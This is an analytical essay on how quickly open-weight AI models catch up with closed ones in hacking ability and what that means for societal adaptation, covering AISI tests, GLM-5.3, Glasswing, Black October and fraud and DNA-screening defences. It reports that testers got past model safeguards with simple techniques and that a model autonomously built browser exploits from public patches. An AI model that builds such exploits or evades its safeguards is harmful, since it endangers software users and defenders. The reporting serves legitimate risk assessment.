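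The general lag of open models behind closed ones may not have grown between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 estimate of four months falls within the 90% interval for 2025, which ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months around a central estimate of 3.5, and Epoch AI changed how it averages. The gap also varies a lot. For a while in 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, whereas Raschka's index puts it 71 days behind at launch.

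The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1 and came out 64 days after it. Nobody had released a better open model by 3 December, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. For a defender worried about Fable 5.1's capabilities, L was 64 days, because the buffer ran out when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. The 93-day figure also counts the time since then.

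The lag between open and closed models is estimated separately for hacking, partly because closed models improved at it so abruptly. Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model constructs attacks, and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. A jump like that leaves open models with more catching up to do. But a lag in one field is weak evidence of the lag in others. Open models were also about seven months behind on reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI.

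All the general estimates may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Companies also don't always release their best models. Mozilla's figures suggest that the gap may nevertheless be narrowing, since the length of task that open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla also found that the gap resets with every release cycle, so this is a poor forecast.

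### What AISI tested

AISI used two kinds of test. The narrow one was a set of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually needed a security expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

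In the broader test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

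These results are for weakly defended targets. The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also had only a few such networks, so it puts more weight on the narrow tasks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and probably underestimated them slightly.

The fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 is based on two open models in 2026, and AISI warned that this fall did not show whether open models would soon repeat the recent leap by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Barry's later estimate of 6–7 months suggests that the narrowing didn't continue, though the use of different tests could also explain the higher figure. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out but still well below the strongest closed American models.

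AISI's prices illustrate Toner's point about cost. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but its safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who simply asked again.

### Comparing the lag with one law

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act shows how far apart B and R can be. Taking the Spanish school case of September 2023 as the first clear warning, senators introduced the bill nine months later, in June 2024. The president signed it after another 11 months, in May 2025, and platforms had 12 more months to prepare for the removal rule:

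R = 9 + 11 + 12 = 32 months

Suppose a similar law had to deal with a capability that nobody had forecast (F = 0). With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the public would be exposed for 25 to 28 months after the open model appeared. The year platforms had to prepare is alone longer than the lag. To be ready in time, Congress would have needed a forecast at least 25 months before the first frontier model and would have had to start work immediately.

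Face-swapping software arguably gave society an early warning about fake intimate images in 2018. The long notice did little good because most legislators waited to act until there were victims they could name. We should therefore count the time society has to prepare from when the people who have to respond believe the forecast. Better uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people cause harm, won't add much to that time if officials ignore them.

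Other responses are fast enough that a lag of several months matters. The US telecoms regulator took 18 days to rule on cloned voices, and a bank can change its rules for large payments without asking a legislature. If a response takes six months, extending the lag from four months to seven eliminates the entire two months of exposure. For a law that takes as long as TAKE IT DOWN did, the same extension would cut exposure by only about a tenth.

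### Does open release use up the buffer?

If a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model on the day it is ready, the lag L is zero and the buffer shrinks to whatever warning earlier forecasts gave. Everyone can see the new capability, including attackers, who can start using it at once. If the developer instead publishes a model that is six months behind, defenders keep the lag, but hosted models have already shown most people what AI of that level can do. The main difficulty with using open release to drive adaptation is that the releases that add most to public knowledge also give defenders the least time to prepare.

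Supporters of open release reasonably reply that keeping the most capable models private doesn't give everyone equal warning. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an open model with comparable hacking ability came out in August, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A small hospital outside the programme could benefit from the resulting patches but couldn't use the model to check its own systems. Giving more defenders hosted access would fix much of that without ending the delay before attackers get similar capabilities.

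No one controls the lag, however, because it depends on the fastest open developer anywhere. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in early December, was 175 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, but that gave defenders no extra time because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out. If American developers alone agreed to wait longer, the lag would stay the same as long as a Chinese company was ahead of them.

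### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, but that by the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive. This timing problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. His example was an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

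Gradual release is a sensible response to uncertainty about harms, because people discover them while the systems are still weak. Publishing weights makes the loss of control worse. The abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data, for example, were discovered too late for anyone to recall the model. Collingridge put more hope in decisions that are easy to reverse than in better prediction. By that standard, a hosted release is clearly better. Open weights are easier to defend when a model is so limited that society could tolerate the harm if releasing it proved to be a mistake.

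Technology lawyers call a related difficulty the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, attributed it in 2011 to laws written as if technology will stand still, and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower at updating them. To address the first cause, lawmakers can base a rule on the harm, as Congress did by treating real and synthetic images alike in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so a better generator doesn't make the law obsolete. To address the second, they can give an agency standing powers in advance, so that most of the deciding happens before the capability appears. This is roughly what let the telecoms regulator rule on cloned voices so quickly.

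Officials may also use standing powers on harmless models. This worry is central to the best-known argument for resilience.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects will arrive slowly, because companies must first build products around a new capability, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that to address misuse, governments should invest in resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, before they restrict what companies may release.

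Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from computer security. Companies responded to internet worms by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and improving their patching, and nobody restricted access to computers. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software strange inputs until something breaks, have found flaws for years on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download fuzzers for free, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was rough, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

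Narayanan and Kapoor distrust nonproliferation because it depends on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that makes training cheaper could make it fail, and to keep it working, a government would need to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish. Toner shares much of this view, and their positions on delay also overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could usefully give defenders more time, and Toner supports delaying open release when that gives society more time to adapt.

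Slow diffusion is much less reassuring about misuse than about jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor recognise, because defenders often have to reorganise a company or institution, while attackers can do harm without doing so. The obstacles that slow AI's effect on employment also slow a school or hospital that needs new security software, so they lengthen R without changing B. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, made this point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replied to such worries that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. That is true of a patch for widely used software, but each hospital still has to install it.

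The case for resilience is weakest on politics, because resilience needs legislatures to fund it, agencies to work together and somebody to pass warnings on to thousands of local organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American federal government is bad at this, and that officials are tempted to act against a few AI companies because the president can do that alone. They show that resilience is possible and probably cheaper than a strict ban, but not that governments can build it within the few months by which open models now trail closed ones.

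### Can AI speed up adaptation?

Even if AI shortens the buffer, it might also speed up the response. A model can find flaws, draft patches, summarise evidence for a regulator and test a new rule for loopholes. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) saw some reason for hope that autumn even in reports of overstretched security teams, because they meant that people were busy patching. Toner also wants defenders to use frontier models against attackers who have older ones, but only as one part of the strategy. A reader of her essay added that "automation isn't automatic", so the defenders who prepare will benefit most.

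The limit is the work that AI can't hurry, such as winning a vote or persuading people to install an update. Let H be the part of the response that takes the same time however good AI gets, and A the part that AI can speed up. Suppose AI makes both A and AI progress itself s times as fast, so that the buffer shrinks by the same factor. The response is then in time only if

H + A/s ≤ B/s, or sH + A ≤ B

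Suppose, using invented figures, that the buffer is 12 months and a response takes three months of H, which stays fixed, and six months of A, which shrinks as AI progress speeds up. At the current pace, the response takes nine months and is ready in time. At double the pace, the buffer and the response are both six months. At triple the pace, the buffer is four months but the response takes five, so it is late. If progress keeps accelerating, any response that includes some H will eventually be late, which is a version of Toner's warning.

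Institutions can still reduce H by doing the slow work beforehand. A regulator can get its powers in advance, and a hospital can decide now who may shut down a system during an attack. In software, automatic updates have removed much of the delay. But *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox from fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet sent to users.

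## What happened when open models reached advanced hacking ability in 2026?

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, a little under five months after Anthropic announced a model with similar hacking ability and decided not to sell it. Those months were an adaptation buffer of the kind Toner describes, because selected defenders had the stronger model first and good reason to expect an open one. The defenders found flaws much faster than anybody could fix them. By early October, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. A run of critical flaws and break-ins followed later that month, and it is hard to say how much open models contributed.

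### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February. Fasano and colleagues, writing for the company, describe it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something its makers never intended, such as handing private files to a stranger. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but kept it off the market, and started Project Glasswing to give access to companies and open-source projects that look after important software. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the following months, because such models shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

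In June the US Commerce Department's export-control order forced Anthropic to temporarily take two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, at the start of September. But on 16 June, while the US government was restricting American models, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* pointed out that export controls could not restrict a model that a Chinese company was giving away.

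That headline overstates the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which government testers found to be level with hosted models from February. It was still a large step for open models. It cost roughly half as much to run as the leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained it partly on the output of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If they were right, hosted releases had helped to shorten the lag between hosted and open models. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 then outperformed GLM-5.2 in CAISI's hacking tests before Z.ai released its next model.

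Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners got the model first, in what Z.ai called a "staged approach to release", according to the website traeai. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws with GLM-5.3. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented all this as a challenge to Mythos' restricted access, and argued that volunteer open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

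Two weeks is long enough to test whether a model refuses bad requests but very short for repairing software, since Google's Project Zero allows 90 days to fix a single flaw. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

GLM-5.3's safeguards also did little. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check it.

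GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld, at building exploits. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). It had more trouble carrying out whole attacks. When the security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with several stages, it completed three of them at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for any open model, but the leading hosted models did better.

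### What defenders did with the five months

Six weeks into Glasswing, Anthropic said that its researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects, as Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. Most were candidates that a person still had to check. In October, Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand in six months. At that pace, checking the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, several times longer than the lag of open models behind closed ones in hacking.

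Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings in open-source software. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has examined it several times, including in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (September 2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (November 2026). The November column below also draws on *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project.

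| Anthropic's findings | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not yet marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Maintainers had fixed 217 of the roughly 5,100 findings reported to them, or about 4%, down from about 9% in early September. Those fixes covered only 0.6% of all 37,966 findings, but that figure is a poor measure of the programme because most findings had not reached a maintainer. More than half of the reports were less than two months old. Anthropic also did not update the ledger from May until September, so it may be slow to record fixes. Even so, maintainers had fixed only 15 more findings since early September while receiving nearly 2,800 new reports, which suggests that repair was not keeping up.

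The ledger also leaves out a large part of Glasswing, because it never includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). Microsoft's monthly updates give some idea of that work. According to Ullrich's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (2026), Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in July, not counting another 427 in Chromium, the software underneath its browser. In October it fixed more than 1,400, which was more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. Microsoft credited language models for the volume.

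Not all of this was due to Mythos, and defenders outside Glasswing had some capability of their own. Vulnerability reports on the code-sharing site GitHub had already risen fourfold between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, and more than twice as many people were filing them, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). In June the security company Aisle said its own AI agents had beaten Mythos in several tests, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported.

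Maintainers had the least help. In VulnCheck's view, the free scanning service that Anthropic announced in October for projects that sign up leaves more of the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had to read all 34 published reports and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real. Results from one project aren't enough to refute that figure, and some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs that don't affect security.

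Volunteers who maintain open-source software can't assign engineers to handle thousands of reports the way a company like Microsoft can. An extra month before the open release would probably have produced thousands more findings but few extra repairs to open-source software. Money might have helped maintainers more than earlier access to a better model.

### Exploits made from published fixes

Honeypot records from 2002 and 2003 suggest that attackers have long learned from published fixes. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how quickly and cheaply an open model could now do the attacker's work.

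The team chose Firefox because Mozilla puts security fixes into its public source code before it ships them to users. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, as KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the team gave GLM-5.3 simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of release. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The team first told the model to look for fixes that users didn't have yet, and it then worked without further help.

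The model succeeded against all six versions, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, although the researchers had told the model it was a security exercise. Against the latest versions, the model also needed another flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October version, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

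The $1,000 figure excludes the cost of preparation. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would pay an amount between those two figures, but a group with a working setup could reuse or sell it. The researchers also spent a similar amount on Google Chrome and failed to break in. They don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome would withstand attacks using better instructions or a stronger open model, and they make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

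Before the summer, building such exploits required a restricted model. In Anthropic's study, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 more from 21 patches for the core of Windows, where it had no access to the source code. Anthropic noted that its public models could also build some with their safeguards off. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours. The two studies' success rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted individual patches and Epoch AI counted browser versions. Within a few months of Anthropic's result, anyone who could rent computers could attempt similar work.

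Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which is real adaptation but may still be too slow. If a fix becomes visible a week before users have it, and attackers need two days to build an exploit, they have five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. A company can do this easily enough, but it goes against how open-source projects normally work.

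### Black October

On 21 and 22 October so many serious flaws and break-ins came to light that people started calling the month "Black October". Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026) lists about a dozen of them. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. They let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Word of them leaked before the fixes were ready, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), and PHP's developers had to schedule emergency repairs. By 23 October attackers were using the flaws, as Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*.

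GitLab, which many organisations use to store their code, disclosed a flaw with the highest possible severity score. It affected versions going back 12 years that customers run on their own servers (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years*, 2026). An attacker soon tried to exploit it on the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system. The project had promptly installed the new version of GitLab, but after the attempt it discovered that the upgrade had not fixed the same flaw in Ruby, the language GitLab is written in, and it had to rebuild the server (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026).

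The other incidents on the list are varied. Someone published a version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models, that contained a password stealer. The hosting company Zeabur decided to close after intruders compromised 321,810 accounts. *Is this the new cyber normal?*, by the developer Silcock (2026), adds some Linux flaws that somebody accidentally posted in the wrong group chat.

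These events had different causes, and few of them are clearly linked to open models. The GitLab flaw had existed since 2014, which fits the idea of a security overhang, and better tools of any kind could have exposed it. The clearest link to AI involved Claude, a hosted product. The Indian company eMudhra, which vouches for the identity of websites, had used very weak secret keys, one of which was the number 4. A researcher said that Claude had broken them with a single request.

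In a case closer to the fears about openness, Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for breaking into the software company ConnectWise. The group had used ARTEX, a freely available framework for AI agents that test defences, against more than 2,250 organisations, making about 2,900 login attempts a minute. In some cases it gained privileged access in under three hours. A framework is different from a model's weights, but nobody can withdraw either from the people who misuse it.

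A week later, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigators said the attackers had prepared for months and hijacked one of the exchange's own AI tools, so this theft also provides little evidence about open weights.

### Did attackers use more flaws?

The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, the French news site Clubic reported from VulnCheck's data. The share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of different flaws they used roughly doubled, from under 700 in 2025 to about 1,400.

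The doubling doesn't mean that the damage doubled. One flaw in PHP can matter more than hundreds in obscure programs, and analysts with AI tools may have become better at noticing attacks. Still, the doubling doesn't fit the view that AI only filled the register with harmless bugs.

Attackers seem to have exploited a smaller share of the flaws that Anthropic reported. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public register to the company and found that attackers had exploited two of them, compared with about six expected at the general rate. Warning maintainers privately may have helped, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and Anthropic may have looked at software that interests criminals less.

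### Joshua Saxe's case for wide access

Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that Washington was worrying about the wrong model. A hacker who uses a hosted model leaves a record of methods and targets on the provider's servers, and Saxe thought this had kept many attackers away from AI agents. With GLM-5.2, they could avoid leaving that record because the model could run privately on eight H200 chips, and training it to accept any request would be trivial. Saxe expected an underground market in access to such models. Meanwhile, the government had cut defenders off from Mythos, which ran on servers where staff watched for misuse around the clock.

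On 1 July, Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that companies should offer their best hosted models widely, with monitoring, and that American companies should also publish stronger open ones. Saxe reasoned that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before they release it. Defenders may also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation without it. Saxe added that criminals had been able to use AI to write scams for several years, and it had not transformed crime.

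Most of this strongly supports hosted access, but the argument for publishing weights is different. Saxe accepts that American open models would give attackers "more capability in the shadows", but thinks it would be worse if most AI in democracies ran on Chinese models that carry out commands on their servers. That may be a good reason to publish weights, but it has nothing to do with helping society adjust, and whether it outweighs the misuse depends on a guess about what a Chinese supplier might do.

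The point about skilled attackers also leaves out less skilled ones. A gang that could never afford an expert gains a great deal from a model that replaces one. Saxe predicted roughly this in June. Anthropic's ledger suggests that wider access to a model that finds flaws would not by itself get them repaired. Saxe's more practical advice is to use AI to fix the neglected problems that let most intruders in, such as outdated software, exposed administration pages and accounts without a second login step.

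### Would an open Mythos in April have been "fine"?

Saxe and others were answering warnings made in the week of the Mythos announcement. Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users, the consequences "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would have access to previously unknown flaws in nearly all software.

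Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was sceptical from the start. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he expected open developers to need 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed laboratory could do, and saw that delay as a healthy balance. He also guessed that a model of this size would need around a hundred H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, which would put it out of most people's reach. He acknowledged what he didn't know, including how bad software security was and how much defenders could fix with a few months of private access.

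Both reassuring estimates were too high. A comparable open model arrived less than five months after the announcement, and about six months after Anthropic's staff began using the company's own model. Once Epoch AI had its setup in place, it paid about $1,000 for an attack on a browser with some 200 million users.

On 6 October Lambert nevertheless went further, writing that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little sign that much had changed. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. He said that those who warned of crippling damage had made a testable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

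This is a fair challenge, but the evidence for it is incomplete. By the time GLM-5.3 was released, defenders had spent the spring and summer searching their software for flaws with Mythos and other models, and Microsoft alone had fixed hundreds in a month. Most of those flaws were still unfixed in April. A quiet September could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the delay before an open release gave defenders enough time. We can't tell which, because we don't know what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly.

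A month is also a short time for attacks to appear. In the phf case of 1996, intrusions rose sharply only about two months after someone published a script that automated the attack. Criminals have to build tools around a new model, choose targets and get in, and many victims discover an intrusion only long afterwards. Black October came less than two months after the release of GLM-5.3, so it would also be hasty to blame the model for everything that surfaced that week.

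Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, after steady criticism. He largely stood by what he had written, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He thought "fine" still described this well enough for people who already expected a difficult few years, but understated the turbulence for everyone else. He gave more credit to those who had warned of a new period of instability, and found Mowshowitz's version of the warning more reasonable than the others, although so far the chaos had been limited to organisations that run large digital products.

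Discussing the Firefox study, Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is one step in a longer crime. The attacker must still get victims to visit the page and then profit from what the exploit steals. These other steps probably explain part of the calm, but they are less reassuring as protection because AI agents are getting better at them too.

The prediction of outright disaster had not come true by the end of October, and Lambert deserves credit for stating publicly what would count against his view. But the absence of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Saxe explained in June, no AI company has a record of the requests when someone runs the model on rented or stolen chips. Investigators usually see only the break-in.

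## Do defences against weaker AI work against new kinds of threat?

By late 2026 people had some defences against fake photographs, cloned voices and AI-built exploits. Those defences prepare society for the next threat only if they keep working when attacks change. An attack can improve, as when a cloned voice becomes more convincing. Attackers can also switch to a different attack, as when a criminal stops imitating relatives and sells fake investments instead. A defence may still work after one of these changes but not the other.

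### What each defence depends on

Some defences look for flaws typical of a particular model, such as merged hands in a picture or clumsy wording in an email. These defences will probably fail first, because developers remove such flaws to improve their products. Detection software trained on the output of older generators is also less reliable on the output of newer ones.

A second group of defences guards a particular route of attack. For example, a patch closes a hole in a program, and a company that makes DNA to order can check what its customers request. These defences can work against a much more capable attacker as long as the attacker has to use that route.

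Other defences pay no attention to the attacker's tools. A hospital with good backups can restore its files whether a teenager or an AI agent locked them. Verified identity, fast updates, staff who are trained to stop a suspicious payment, and laws written around a harm all work in a similar way, so they should carry over best. But even these assume something about the attack:

| Defence | What it assumes | What gets past it |
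|---|---|---|
| Looking for merged hands in a picture | The generator makes this mistake | A better generator |
| Comparing DNA orders with a list of known dangers | The order resembles something on the list | An unfamiliar design, or a supplier that doesn't check |
| Calling back on a known number | The criminal is posing as somebody the victim knows | A hijacked phone, or a scam without impersonation |
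| Backups | The attacker wants to destroy or lock the data | Theft of the data |
| Fast updates | A fix exists | An attack on a flaw nobody has reported |

### Recognising a voice or calling back

Barrington and colleagues found that most listeners already mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker. Better clones will make listening even less useful as a check. But calling back on a known number works however good the imitation was, because the call reaches the real person.

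A theft from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, shows how much depends on who places the call. In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Then a caller, apparently a senior partner at a well-known law firm, phoned to confirm the request. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, and €95 million left the bank.

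So the chairman got confirmation from a second person, but the criminals supplied it. Ringing the law firm's own switchboard would probably have exposed them.

Fideuram's next steps worked better. It quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which helped to recover roughly €53 million. About €36 million disappeared through foreign accounts and cryptocurrencies. Tracing and freezing money is useful after a fraud no matter how the criminals got the victim to pay.

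*Deepfake Attack* (2026), a blog post by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, reports that banks are adding call-backs, delays and second approvers for large transfers. But nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how much money call-backs save. The argument for them relies on how they work and on individual incidents, such as this one and the failed attempt on Ferrari.

### Which controls reduced fraud losses?

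The best figures on fraud controls come from Britain, where a refund rule for victims of payment fraud took effect in October 2024. *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation by Frontier Economics commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, found that losses over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule took effect. This implies that about £275 million a year was still being lost. The regulator adds that the number of scams fell by nearly 35,000, and that the firms with the worst fraud beforehand improved most.

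The rule makes banks pay for fraud but lets them decide how to stop it, so nobody has to rewrite the rule when criminals find a new trick.

Losses to criminals who pose as a bank or the police also fell, by 12% from 2024 to 2025, and losses from scams that imitate a chief executive or a supplier reached record lows, according to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association. Voice cloning became cheaper and better over the same period, without the surge in impersonation losses that some people might have expected. UK Finance credits the industry's spending on prevention and, for the first half of 2025, education campaigns. Banks have an interest in that explanation, and the totals don't show how much of the fall was due to the refund rule instead.

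They also can't rule out that criminals moved to other scams. Losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams each reached a record in 2025, and together they rose 35% to £437 million (Payment Expert, 2026). Investment fraud rose 40%. Scams that redirect a payment by impersonating someone fell from more than half of this kind of loss in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025.

The trend continued in the first half of 2026. Losses from payments that victims made themselves rose 22% to £316 million, while losses from payments made without the customer's permission fell 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These figures don't contradict the evaluation, which covered one payment system in the rule's first year, and losses might have risen further without the rule. But total losses can keep growing even when a defence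 works against one scam.

The difference between the two totals fits the way identity checks work. A bank can stop a thief by checking that the customer asked for the payment. But a customer who has fallen for a fake investment did ask for it, so the check succeeds and the money goes to the fraudster. Calling the investment firm back doesn't help either, because the only number the victim has for it belongs to the criminals.

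None of these figures shows how many scams used AI. Open Banking (2026), the British body for payments made through third-party apps, passed on anecdotal reports from firms that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different. If those reports are right, the figures mostly measure how well old controls stop better versions of familiar scams, which is easier than stopping a new kind of threat.

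### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company, and many of these companies run software that compares each order with known toxins and pathogens. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that software would recognise dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them. The study used design programs that anyone could download. It was done entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the designs would have worked.

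The software flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the redesigned ones, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. There is no overall average for detection before the update, but one program flagged only about 23% of the redesigned versions, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After the update, average detection was 72%, apparently for all the designs, according to eWeek, and 97% for the designs most likely to work, according to Wittmann and colleagues.

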